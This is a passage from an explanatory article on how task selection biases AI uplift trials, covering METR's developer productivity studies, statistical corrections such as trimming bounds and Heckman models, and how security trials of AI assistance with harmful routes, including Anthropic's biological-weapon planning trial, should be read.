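Even if METR is right about the direction, the size of the error depends on two unknowns, how much work developers withheld and how much AI would have saved on it. Starting from TFD's 6%, here is what it would take for the true average saving to be 20%:

| Share of work withheld | Average saving needed on withheld work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 146% (impossible) |
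| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 50% | 34% |

Every possible value in the right-hand column is far above the 12% that TFD found on submitted tasks with high predicted savings. For the true average to be 20%, the withheld tasks would therefore have to be much better suited to AI than any large group of tasks in the data. Tasks that take two hours with AI instead of 20 would be that well suited, but the only evidence for savings that large is what developers say, and in the first trial they were wrong about their own savings by nearly 40 percentage points.

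TFD also arrived at a saving of 20%, by making a rough adjustment for both kinds of selection, on tasks and on developers:

1. Assume that half the tasks are missing and that AI would save 7 points more on them, which is the gap between the 12% and the 5%. Averaging 6% and 13% gives 9.5%.
2. Take the developer with the largest estimated saving, 25%, and make the same adjustment for missing tasks. Averaging 25% and 32% gives 28.5%.
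3. Assume that half the developers are missing and resemble that one. Averaging 9.5% and 28.5% gives 19%, or TFD's 20% before rounding.

Most of the increase comes from the last step. Accounting for missing tasks alone raises the estimate from 6% to 9.5%, and treating half of all developers as copies of the most successful participant then doubles it. The first step also depends on interpreting METR's 30% to 50% as a possible share of tasks.

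TFD says that the post can't truly correct for selection, because there is no data on the missing observations, and that it deliberately uses values that lean towards large savings. TFD also warns readers not to take any of the numbers as a personal best guess. The 20% is best read as what the result might be if selection were severe, and it would be a mistake to quote it as METR's result with the bias removed.

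### Reasons the estimate might not be a lower bound

Developers may withhold a task because it is unpleasant to do by hand, whether or not AI makes it faster. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed most of them down. METR considered whether they accepted slower work because it was easier, and some said that working with AI took less effort. If the developers in example B had chosen which 24 tasks to withhold by tedium alone, and tedium had nothing to do with time saved, the remaining 76 would on average still show a saving of 21.5%. Withholding tasks would then have made the trial's estimate somewhat less precise but would not have biased it.

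It is also hard to decide which tasks belong in the average. Some developers told METR that they attempt different kinds of tasks now that they have agents. In May 2026 METR distinguished three measures of uplift, on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and showed that they can differ widely when AI changes what people do. Suppose that half of the 24 withheld tasks in example B are jobs that nobody would do without AI, such as building a small tool that would be nice to have. The average saving over the 88 tasks that the developers would have done anyway is then 16%. If all 24 are such jobs, the average saving over the remaining tasks is 9.3%, and the trial's estimate was correct for the old tasks.

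This may not be rare. In a study of its own staff's coding sessions, METR (2026) cites an internal survey at Anthropic in which 27% of the work done with Claude would not have been done otherwise. One METR staff member judged that about three and a half of eight finished pieces of work fell into this category. A large time saving on such work overstates its value, because people had previously decided the work wasn't worth the time.

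Problems that arise after assignment can bias the estimate in either direction. If developers abandon no-AI tasks that are going badly, AI looks less useful than it is, which agrees with METR's claim. The time saved overstates the benefit if developers do quicker, lower-quality work when they have AI, and understates it if they use AI to write more tests. Running agents in parallel adds an error whose direction depends on how each developer fills in a timesheet.

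"Lower bound" also refers only to how selection shifts the estimate on average, not to sampling error. The interval for the new developers is −15% to +9%, so the true effect could be a slowdown even on the submitted tasks. METR is therefore not claiming that AI saves at least 4%.

METR is probably right about the average time saved on the tasks these developers now do. The developers said they were withholding tasks because AI would help with them, and in both trials their forecasts were somewhat related to the real savings. The claim is weaker for the work they would have done without AI, and weaker still for the value of what they produce.

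### What METR has done since

In a February 2026 post, METR proposed six approaches to future research. Three would modify the randomised trial by making it shorter and better paid, giving everyone the same task, or randomising by developer instead of by task. The other three were observing how developers use AI, sending them questionnaires, and testing AI agents working alone. Much of METR's productivity research since then has not included a no-AI arm.

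The study of coding sessions has the opposite selection problem to the trial. METR took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The ratio of that estimate to the time actually spent ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

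People mostly use AI where they expect it to help, so the transcripts leave out the work it is bad at. If the developers in example B used AI only for the 30 tasks on which it saves 60% of the time, their transcripts would omit the other 70 tasks and show them working 2.5 times as fast. METR therefore treats its ratios as a soft upper bound. The language model's estimates were also usually higher than those of the staff who checked them.

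The trial's lower bound and the transcripts' upper bound can't be combined into a range for the true value, because they bound different quantities. The trial covers open-source developers from August 2025 onwards, while the transcripts cover seven people at METR in January 2026.

In the transcripts, the person with the highest ratio ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suggests that a trial in which developers do one task at a time may understate what AI can do for people who work this way. This is another reason to think the estimate is low, and it would apply even if nobody withheld any tasks.

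Other evidence is less like a trial. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work, and gave reasons to doubt the size of the increases they reported. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He concluded that, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was of equal quality, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

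These sources don't depend on developers agreeing to give up AI, so they don't lose AI enthusiasts as the second trial did. But they also don't assign AI access at random, so someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. The first trial showed that such guesses can be far off, even when they come from the people doing the work.

METR returned to randomisation in November 2026, with the pilot in which everyone worked on one fixed task. Participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that the others reached in eight. METR calls this a 1.8-times speed-up, which is a −45% change in time on the scale of its earlier trials.

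Participants in the pilot couldn't withhold tasks and didn't have to refuse any to avoid working without AI. However, the 1.8 figure can't be compared with the −18% or the −4%, which measure the gain from having AI rather than none on the tasks developers were willing to submit.

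## How the methods perform under realistic patterns of task choice

Once a task has entered a trial, the main unknown is how the people who skipped it would have done. Nobody learns this in a real trial. But example A is invented, so we can fill in the missing results and check each method against the truth. For people who skip the task, the table gives the success rates they would have if they had to attempt it:

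| Group | People in each arm | Success without AI | Success with AI | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-attempters | 40 | 25% | 37.5% | +12.5 |
| AI-only attempters | 20 | 5% | 15% | +10 |
| Never-attempters | 40 | 5% | 10% | +5 |
| Everyone | 100 | 13% | 22% | +9 |

At these rates, the 40 always-attempters have ten successes without AI and 15 with it. The AI-only attempters add three, so the analyst sees ten successes without AI and 18 with it. The true effect of access is therefore 8 points. AI raises the success rate of the always-attempters by 12.5 points, and would raise the overall rate by 9 points if everyone attempted the task.

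### Each method's answer in example A

In this table, "uninformative" means that a range includes the truth but also includes zero, so it doesn't settle whether AI helps.

| Question | Method | Answer | Truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Count non-attempts as failures | +8 | +8 | Right |
| Always-attempters | Compare success per attempt | +5 | +12.5 | Wrong |
| Always-attempters | Principal scores based on experience | +9 | +12.5 | Wrong |
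| Always-attempters | Let the two strata's success with AI differ by a factor of up to 2 | −2.5 to +11 | +12.5 | Wrong |
| Always-attempters | Trimming bounds | −25 to +20 | +12.5 | Uninformative |
| Always-attempters | Trimming within experience groups | −2.5 to +20 | +12.5 | Uninformative |
| Always-attempters | Trimming, if always-attempters do at least as well as AI-only attempters | +5 to +20 | +12.5 | Right |
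| Everyone attempts | Run a trial that makes everyone attempt | +9 | +9 | Right, if compulsion doesn't affect performance |
| Everyone attempts | Selection model, correlation 0 | +5 | +9 | Wrong |
| Everyone attempts | Selection model, correlation +0.5 | +7 | +9 | Wrong, but close |
| Everyone attempts | Worst-case bounds | −52 to +48 | +9 | Uninformative |
| Everyone attempts | Worst-case bounds, if skippers would do no better than attempters | −7 to +20 | +9 | Uninformative |

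Counting non-attempts as failures correctly estimates only the effect of access to AI. 8 points would be about a third too low as an estimate of the effect on always-attempters.

Comparing success per attempt underestimates the effect on always-attempters by 7.5 points, because a third of the AI arm's attempters are AI-only attempters, whose success rate is 22.5 points lower than that of always-attempters. Using principal scores to account for experience removes about half of this error. The resulting estimate of +9 points equals the true effect if everyone attempted, but only by coincidence.

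The sensitivity analysis fails because the analyst considered factors only up to 2, but with AI, always-attempters succeed 2.5 times as often as AI-only attempters. The analyst could not have told from the counts that 2 was too low.

The selection model gives the wrong answer whenever it uses the same correlation in both arms. The true rates imply a correlation of about 0.55 without AI and 0.44 with it. An analyst who tried every shared correlation from −1 to +1 would report a range of −12 to +8, which excludes the true value.

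A randomised bonus for attempting the task would help. Suppose it leads the same 20 people to attempt the task in the no-AI arm as AI does in the AI arm. Then 60 people attempt it without AI and 11 succeed, compared with 18 of 60 in the AI arm. The difference is 11.7 percentage points, which is the true effect for those 60 people. Extending the estimate to the remaining 40 is harder. Without AI they would succeed 5% of the time, the same as the 20 who attempted because of the bonus, but under the bell curve success keeps falling as willingness falls. Fitted to these counts, the model gives a no-AI success rate of about 11% if everyone attempted, when the true rate is 13%.

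The same counts could arise if AI instead drew in skilled people who had found the task dull. Suppose that, with AI, these people succeed in 12 of 20 attempts and the always-attempters in 6 of 40. The total is still 18 successes in 60 attempts, so every analysis of the counts gives the same answer as before. But AI now lowers the always-attempters' success rate from 25% to 15%, a fall of 10 percentage points. The range of +5 to +20 excludes this effect and gets its direction wrong, while the range of −25 to +20 still includes it.

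### Five patterns of choice after assignment

Whether an assumption is reasonable therefore depends on why people attempt some tasks and not others. Five patterns are plausible in uplift trials:

| Pattern | How AI looks if analysts compare only attempted or finished tasks | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI encourages weaker participants to start | Less useful than it is | Principal ignorability |
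| People abandon long tasks when denied AI | Less useful than it is | Unfinished tasks would have taken as long as finished ones |
| AI draws people from one task to another | More or less useful, depending on who moves | Monotonicity |
| A task opens only after success at an earlier one | Usually less useful than it is | Principal ignorability |
| People choose by difficulty | Less useful than it is, if AI leads them to try harder tasks | Skipped tasks resemble attempted ones |

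Example A follows the pattern in which AI encourages weaker participants to start. Monotonicity holds there, and so does the assumption that always-attempters do at least as well as the people AI draws in. The RNA-measurement task in the Active Site trial may be a real case of this pattern. Before measuring an unknown sample, participants had to produce a correct standard curve, a set of reference measurements. Hong and colleagues report that 14 of the 77 people in the AI arm did so, compared with 7 of the 76 in the internet arm. Of these, eight in the AI arm and five in the internet arm completed the task. The AI arm was ahead in overall success (10% against 7%) but behind among people who had produced a correct curve (57% against 71%). Chance could easily explain differences this small.

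Comparisons of completion time can mislead when participants abandon long tasks because they lack AI. Suppose each arm has ten tasks, of which eight take 4 hours by hand and two take 20, and AI halves the time each task takes. Developers without AI give up on both long tasks. Their finished tasks average 4 hours, while the AI arm's ten average 3.6, so AI appears to save 0.4 hours per task. The true saving averages 2 hours on tasks that developers would finish either way, and 3.6 hours over all ten. Trimming two tasks from the AI arm, so that both arms have eight, gives a saving between 0 hours (if the fastest two are trimmed) and 2 hours (if the slowest two are). The true saving on tasks finished either way is at the top of that range because the abandoned tasks are the slowest ones.

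A forecast of task length made before assignment can solve this problem. If the analyst knows which tasks were expected to be long, comparing short tasks only with other short tasks gives the correct 2 hours. Forecasts work less well when people give up on tasks for reasons they didn't foresee, as METR's developers did when tasks proved too hard.

When AI draws people from one task to another, results for a single task can mislead even if the analysis includes everyone. Suppose each participant has time for either debugging or documentation, and half of those who choose each task succeed, with or without AI. Without AI, 50 people out of 100 choose each task. With AI, 30 people move from documentation to debugging and 20 move the other way, leaving 60 on debugging and 40 on documentation. Successes rise from 25 to 30 at debugging and fall from 25 to 20 at documentation, although AI changed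 nobody's ability at either task. Both changes are correct estimates of the effect of access to AI, but reporting only the debugging result would suggest that AI made people better at debugging.

Trimming also goes wrong here. The analyst assumes that all 50 people who debug without AI would also debug with it. Attempts at debugging rose from 50 to 60, so the analyst removes ten people as newcomers. In fact, only 30 of the 50 would debug with AI, so 30 of the 60 are newcomers.

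The developers who told METR that agents had changed which tasks they attempt may already follow this pattern. Novices in the Active Site trial could also switch between tasks, so Hong and colleagues treated the time to complete a task as a measure of overall efficiency rather than speed at that task. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring all the tasks together, but they then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

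Requiring success at one task before the next filters people by ability. In planning their trial, Hong and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at cell culture and success at virus production. If that is roughly right, people who passed cell culture only because of AI would probably do worse at virus production than the others who reached it. Comparing success with and without AI among people who reached virus production would then understate how much AI helps at that stage.

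People in the AI arm also passed cell culture sooner on average, which left them more time for virus production. Even a correct estimate of AI's effect on people who would reach virus production whichever arm they were in would include the benefit of those extra days. Researchers could separate that benefit from AI's help with virus production itself by giving healthy cells, on a fixed date, to a random half of the people who hadn't yet passed cell culture. Random assignment to receive the cells would probably be a valid instrument.

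Choosing tasks by difficulty distorts the estimated effect of AI less if AI doesn't affect the choice. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks are easy and 40 are hard, and that AI raises success from 50% to 60% on easy tasks and from 10% to 40% on hard ones. If both arms attempt only the easy tasks, the estimated gain of 10 points is correct for those tasks but too low for the whole set, where the average gain is 18 points. If the AI arm attempts all the tasks while the no-AI arm attempts only the easy ones, their success rates are 52% and 50%. AI then appears to add only 2 points, even though it adds at least 10 on both kinds of task.

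Researchers who rate each task's difficulty before assignment can avoid this error by comparing tasks of similar difficulty. These ratings help much less when participants choose tasks by how much they expect to gain from AI, because AI may do one hard task in minutes and be useless on another that is just as hard to do without it.

### When AI also discourages attempts

Example A's range of −25 to +20 for always-attempters relies on AI discouraging nobody. Ding and Lu show how to relax this assumption by setting a ratio, ξ, of no-AI-only attempters to AI-only attempters. With attempt rates of 60% and 40%, the share of always-attempters is

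$$0.60 - \frac{0.20}{1-\xi}.$$

As this share falls, the range of possible effects on them widens:

| No-AI-only attempters for each AI-only attempter | Always-attempters | Range for the effect on them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −25 to +20 |
| One quarter | 33% | −30 to +44 |
| One half | 20% | −50 to +90 |
| Two thirds | 0% | Nobody to measure |

The last row is possible because 40% and 60% add up to only 100%. Without some limit on how many people AI discourages, example A therefore gives no information about the effect on always-attempters.

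The same problem affects one of Ding and Lu's own examples, a trial of two prostate cancer treatments in which 49.6% of patients on one treatment and 38.9% on the other survived the first year. These rates add up to less than 100%, so possibly no patient would have survived on both treatments. Ding and Lu varied ξ up to 0.217 and found that the estimated effect on quality of life hardly changed. But with these survival rates, their formula for the largest possible ξ gives 0.78, so their check covered only part of the possible range.

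Small violations of monotonicity usually matter less than large ones, but they can still make the bounds exclude the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (Okamoto, 2023) gives an example in which 47.5% of people would have an outcome in either arm, 30% only with treatment and 2.5% only without it. The treatment has no effect on the first group, but the second group scores much higher. Trimming gives a range of 0.02 to 1.46 for an effect that is actually zero. The range misses zero by only 0.02, but the error isn't due to sampling, so an analyst with a very large trial could confidently report a benefit that doesn't exist.

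Okamoto addresses this by assuming only that most people respond in the expected direction. If at least 95% of those who would have an outcome without treatment would also have one with it, the range becomes −0.04 to 1.53, which includes zero. In example A, the same limit raises the top of the range from +20 to +22 and leaves the bottom at −25. This range also assumes that the people whom AI discourages would have done as well as everyone else who attempts the task without AI. If they could have done better or worse, the range is about −26 to +26.

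*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on ways of working with AI, shows how much can depend on monotonicity. More people in the control group completed the tasks, so the analysis trimmed 24% of that group's results on one task and 29% on the other. On one task, the treatment lowered scores by 5.0 points, and trimming gave a range of −7.0 to −3.3, so the harm remained. On the other, the estimated gain of 0.8 points became a range of −1.6 to +1.9. The paper advises extra caution about this range because monotonicity was less clear-cut on that task.

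### Simulations in which principal ignorability fails

Simulations let statisticians check a method repeatedly against a known answer. Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, generated 1,000 data sets of 2,000 people for each setting, with half the people in the stratum of interest. When principal ignorability held, weighting by principal scores gave unbiased estimates, and the 95% confidence intervals included the true effect about 94% of the time.

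They then let the strata differ in a way that the recorded characteristic couldn't explain. The unexplained variation between people had a standard deviation of 1. A difference of 0.2 between the strata caused a bias of 0.10, and only about 60% of the intervals included the truth. With a difference of 0.5, a true effect of 0.5 was estimated as 0.75 on average, and only 1% of the intervals included it. It seems plausible that people who would start a hard task unaided differ by half a standard deviation from people who wouldn't.

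Recruiting more participants does not remove the bias caused by omitting a relevant characteristic. In the simulations in *Weighted Approach for Estimating Effects in Principal Strata with Missing Data* (2021), the true effect in one stratum was about 26 percentage points. The method recovered this effect when it used all the relevant characteristics. When one was left out, the estimates averaged 15 to 16 points, whether the simulated trial had 300 people or 2,000. The larger trial only reduced the standard error, from about 10 points to 4, which would make an analyst more confident in a biased estimate.

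In simulations of 500 people, Ding and Lu also found bias when they left out a relevant characteristic. The confidence intervals missed the true value too often for continuous outcomes, such as scores, but remained reliable for yes-or-no outcomes. This is somewhat reassuring for trials that measure whether participants succeed, though the estimates were still biased.

Feller and colleagues also applied principal scores to a large trial of Head Start, an American preschool programme, using 20 characteristics, including a test taken beforehand. Few uplift trials record that much about their participants. Weighting balanced the groups well, but the researchers still called principal ignorability "quite heroic" in this setting.

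### Simulations of selection models

Selection models can work very well with a valid instrument. *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a paper on genetic studies of causation, simulated 10,000 people and removed about half of the outcomes. People with better outcomes were more likely to remain. The true effect was 0.10, and the researchers repeated each simulation 10,000 times:

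| Simulation | Estimate from remaining people only | Heckman estimate | Heckman intervals that include the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid instrument | 0.045 | 0.099 | 95% |
| Valid instrument, yes-or-no cause | −0.009 | 0.099 | 95% |
| Valid instrument, yes-or-no outcome | −0.009 | 0.055 | 72% |
| Instrument also affects the outcome | 0.029 | −0.218 | 0% |

The simulation with a yes-or-no cause most resembles an uplift trial, in which people either have AI or don't. Ignoring selection hid the effect completely, and Heckman's model recovered it. But the standard error was 0.047 with 10,000 people. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, a trial of 200 people would have a standard error of about 0.33, as large as the effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations that uplift researchers often hope to detect.

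In the simulations with a continuous cause, a stronger instrument reduced the standard error, from 0.090 when the instrument explained 0.1% of the variation in who remained to 0.024 at 2% and 0.016 at 10%. Researchers who randomise a bonus should therefore make it large enough to change many people's decisions.

In the simulation in the bottom row of the table, the instrument directly affected the outcome, as a bonus would if it also changed how hard people work. The model's estimate showed substantial harm from a treatment that helped, and was much worse than the estimate with no correction. The direct effect was large, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in outcomes.

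The result for yes-or-no outcomes may look worse than it is. The researchers generated these outcomes with a logistic curve, while Heckman's model uses a normal curve, whose coefficients are typically about 1.7 times smaller for the same effect. Much of the gap between 0.055 and 0.10 could therefore be a difference in units.

*Heckman imputation models for binary or continuous MNAR outcomes and MAR predictors* provides further evidence that the correction can work. In two of its simulations, using only people with complete data underestimated an effect by 19% and 30%. Estimates from Heckman's model, fitted by maximum likelihood, were less than 2% off in both.

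The evidence is less encouraging when there is no instrument. *A Generalized Heckman Model With Varying Sample Selection Bias and Dispersion Parameters* (2020) reports satisfactory estimates without one, but the researchers simulated their data from the same model they then fitted, and an analyst of a real trial doesn't know the correct model. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) proposes a method that requires neither an instrument nor normally distributed errors, though it makes stronger assumptions than trimming does.

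Selection models also need complete information about the characteristics they use. Gorbach, Morris and Carpenter (2026), in *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, tested Heckman's model and seven other approaches on data in which both outcomes and some of these characteristics were missing. No method was consistently unbiased. One method let analysts specify how people with missing data differed from the rest. In most simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they were supposed to, but only when the analysts' guesses were close to the truth. An uplift trial could have the same problem if people who leave early don't fill in the questionnaire about their experience, so researchers should have participants complete it before assignment.

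## Which tasks a productivity or security decision should be based on

AI changes which tasks people do as well as how well they do them. A company may want its estimate of AI's benefit to include the change in tasks, because moving staff onto more useful work is a reason to buy the tools. A security agency is concerned instead that an attacker won't be doing the tasks a trial assigned. Both have to decide which tasks their estimate should cover before any statistical method can help.

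### Old work, new work and value

Suppose task A takes a programmer 10 hours without AI and 9 with it. Task B would take 10 hours without AI and 1 with it, and the programmer does task B only when AI is available.

| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old work (A) | 10 | 9 | 1.11 times |
| New work (A and B) | 20 | 10 | 2 times |

Both speedups are correct, but neither measures the gain in value. With AI, the programmer finishes both A and B in the ten hours that A used to take. If A is worth 1 and B is worth v, the value of those ten hours rises from 1 to 1 + v.

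The programmer's choices limit the possible values of v. Before AI, both tasks took ten hours and the programmer chose A, so B is worth no more than A and v is at most 1. With AI, the programmer could have spent the spare hour on more work like A, which would have been worth one ninth, or about 0.11. The programmer chose B instead, so v is at least 0.11. AI therefore multiplies the value of the programmer's work by between 1.11 and 2, which are the two speedups.

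METR (2026) argues that this ordering holds for any number of tasks. Let t<sub>0</sub> and t<sub>1</sub> be the hours a task takes without and with AI, and let x<sub>0</sub> and x<sub>1</sub> be how many of each task people do before and after they get AI. Adding up over all tasks,

$$\frac{\sum t_0x_0}{\sum t_1x_0} \;\le\; \text{gain in value} \;\le\; \frac{\sum t_0x_1}{\sum t_1x_1}.$$

The left side is the speedup on old work and the right side is the speedup on new work. Economists use the same result to measure inflation. They get different rates from last year's shopping basket and this year's because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

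The two speedups can be close together or far apart. METR's example is an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and writing code changes. Each document or code change takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a code change, the old-work speedup is 33% and the new-work speedup is 50%. If a code change instead takes five hours by hand and one with AI, the speedups are 67% and 200%. Under METR's formula for value, the true gain in the second case is 124%.

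The new-work figure can be too high by any factor. If task B had taken 100 hours by hand, the speedup on new work would be 11 times, but B might still be worth only a ninth as much as A. METR calls tasks like B "Cadillac tasks". In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) describe how one of them began building apps for himself once Claude could produce a working one in a single try. Work that would have taken months took minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

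### Where the ordering can fail

Cunningham and Whitfill prove the ordering for someone who divides a fixed amount of time to produce the most value, provided that doubling every kind of work doubles the total value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised METR's assumptions about how value depends on work. METR's economists accepted that they had simplified their assumptions, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones.

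A more serious weakness is that the ordering depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. Suppose the programmer picks B because it is fun, though it is worth only 0.02. Value then rises by a factor of 1.02, which is less than the speedup on old work. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the ordering, and the developers in its first trial misjudged AI's effect by nearly 40 percentage points.

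A common shortcut is to multiply the share of time that people used to spend on a task by the gain in speed, but this can mislead. For METR's engineer, it gives half the day times a 100% gain, or 50%. The true gain is only 33% if every code change needs its own document, and 100% if code changes can replace documents entirely. More generally, estimates from old time shares are too low when tasks can replace one another and too high when they depend on one another (Cunningham, 2025).

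People may also choose which jobs within a category of work they give to an AI. As METR describes it, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Claude raises overall productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly use it for about 11% of tasks in a US government catalogue of occupations, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high because people bring Claude the particular jobs in each category that it speeds up most, though the estimate's use of the old mix of tasks might suggest it is too low. Windfall Trust finds METR's examples, translation and memo writing, unconvincing, since chatbots can do such work from start to finish.

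### METR's survey of speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about speed and value separately. One of its three questions about value was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as their previous month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

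The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median gain in speed was 3 times. METR had expected an even larger gap. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI changes nothing else. The speedup on the week's work is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9 \text{ times},$$

even if hardly anyone visits the website.

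The survey is better evidence that the gains in speed and value differ than of how large either gain is. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. It paid about 70% of the participants. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly the same answer but didn't. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. It could see public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

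The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence too, partly because the employer gets most of the benefit. It suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose their AI tools for a month, which would give them a reason to answer carefully.

### When choice belongs in a productivity estimate

If a team must fix the same list of bugs with or without AI, its manager needs the speedup on old work. The speedup on new work shows how many more hours a company would need to maintain its current output without AI. A company deciding whether to buy AI tools needs the gain in value, which includes the benefit of doing different work.

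METR thinks the tasks in its 2025 trials probably fell somewhere between the old mix and the new one. Developers who submitted a task had about an even chance of having to do it without AI. Task B would therefore take them 5.5 hours on average, so some tasks like B would be worth submitting and others wouldn't. Such a trial measures the time saved on a mix of tasks that developers would choose only inside a trial. METR saw little sign that AI had changed what developers worked on in the first trial, so the time saved in that trial is a better guide to value.

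A trial can let people choose tasks freely if it measures an outcome common to all their tasks. Park (2025) registered such an experiment, *Generative AI and Task Choice*, with about 250 participants. Everyone first does a simple decoding task and a harder programming task without AI. A control group then picks one of the two to do without AI, while three other groups pick one to do with ChatGPT. The main outcomes are which task people choose, whether it suits their ability, and how their income changes. If access to ChatGPT leads people to switch to programming, any resulting gain or loss in income counts as part of its effect. The registry entry has no results.

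Outside an experiment, income is a poor measure of the value of most technical work, because a salaried programmer earns the same whichever bug they fix. Researchers would instead need managers or independent judges to rate the output without knowing who had AI. These ratings would be less precise than a count of hours, and might have to cover weeks of work to capture the benefit of changing tasks.

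### Attackers choose their own route

In a security trial, an average over assigned tasks can understate the risk because attackers don't have to use an average route. This invented example has three routes to the same harmful goal:

| Route | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 12% | +2 |
| Second | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| Third | 1% | 26% | +25 |

A trial that assigns equal numbers of people to each route finds an average gain of about 10 points. But an attacker who knows these success rates uses the first route without AI and the third with it, so the chance of success rises from 10% to 26%, a gain of 16 points.

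The gain is 16 points rather than 25 because the attacker would never have used the third route without AI. In symbols, if p<sub>r</sub>(1) and p<sub>r</sub>(0) are the chances of success on route r with and without AI, the attacker gains

$$\max_r p_r(1) - \max_r p_r(0).$$

This is never more than the largest gain on any single route, but it can be less than the average. If AI raised the third route only to 11%, the average gain would be nearly 5 points, but the attacker would stay with the first route and gain 2 points. The most dangerous route is therefore the one with the best chance of success with AI, which may not be the one AI improves most.

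Researchers who test several routes can't simply report the largest gain they find, because chance inflates it. If AI has no effect on any of five routes and each estimate has a standard error of 10 points, the largest estimate will average about 12 points. Trials also can't cover every route, as one practitioner warned in an interview with Paskov and colleagues.

Attackers may also use AI better than participants do. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often scored higher than novices who had access to them. Some of those novices would have done better by copying the model's answer, and an attacker could learn to do that. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often fail to distinguish how well users perform with AI today from how well they would perform after a few years of practice. A trial measures current performance, but a decision to release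 a model may depend on how well users would perform with that practice.

### Whether free choice makes a security trial more realistic

Letting participants choose a route makes a trial more realistic in one important respect, because AI can help with the choice itself. Suppose novices without AI can't tell which of the three routes is best and pick one at random. They succeed about 4% of the time. If AI directs everyone to the third route, 26% succeed, a gain of about 22 points. A trial that assigns the routes evenly would show a gain of only 10 points. Participants without AI would still succeed about 4% of the time, but only 14% of those with AI would succeed, because two thirds of them would have to take routes that AI would have steered them away from.

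The objection is that participants choose for their own reasons. Paskov and colleagues point out that students and professionals who stand in for attackers have different motives, incentives and constraints. A participant on an hourly wage may choose whatever looks familiar, interesting or easy. Suppose everyone in the no-AI arm takes the first route, while 80% of the AI arm takes it and the rest take the third. The success rates are then 10% without AI and about 15% with it. This gain of 5 points is less than a third of the gain a determined attacker would get.

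Letting participants choose their tasks is more informative in a productivity trial than in a security trial. The developers in METR's trials are the kind of people whose productivity METR wants to measure, so their preferences are relevant even when those choices make the data harder to analyse. In a security trial, a novice's preference for an easy task is not evidence of what an attacker would do. Participants can also go home when the trial ends, even if they are paid for success. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) lists the persistence of real attackers among the factors that written exercises leave out.

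### Which end of the range matters

A company that wants to claim a benefit needs the bottom of the interval for the effect to be above zero, while a developer that wants to rule out serious uplift needs the top to be below the level that counts as serious. The same result can fail both tests. In Active Site's trial, the interval for cell culture ran from −1.8 to 28.1 points, which neither establishes a benefit nor rules out a gain of 20 points.

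The cost of each mistake determines how strong the evidence must be. Let C be the cost of restricting a model that was harmless, L the cost of releasing one that was dangerous, and p the chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it has the lower expected cost only if

$$p < \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If L is 99 times C, the developer should restrict the model whenever the chance of danger is above 1%, even if the model is probably harmless. The harms of the two possible mistakes are much closer in size when a company is deciding whether to buy AI tools for a team, because it can cancel the subscription.

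The type of decision also affects which errors researchers should worry about most. For instance, leaving out people who quit the no-AI arm because they were stuck makes AI look less helpful than it is. That makes a software vendor's claim of benefit more cautious but an AI developer's claim of safety less cautious.

Anthropic has used the upper end of the range in this way. It released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, though it did not claim to have shown that the model would. The Anthropic system card for Claude Opus 4, the report that accompanied its release, applies similar reasoning to a programming test. Anthropic had planned to rule out a certain level of ability if fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, but it stopped using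 the test for that purpose when 15 of 46 did.

### Anthropic's uplift trials

Few developers have published trials of this kind. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed one such trial for Anthropic and none for the other six. In that trial, two groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

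Anthropic reports that people with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, wrote plans that scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical errors. A written plan leaves out most of the practical difficulty, and a laboratory pilot in 2024 found no evidence of uplift. But that pilot had only eight people, and all of them did surprisingly well, which left AI little room to improve the results. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence of how large the uplift could be on harder work.

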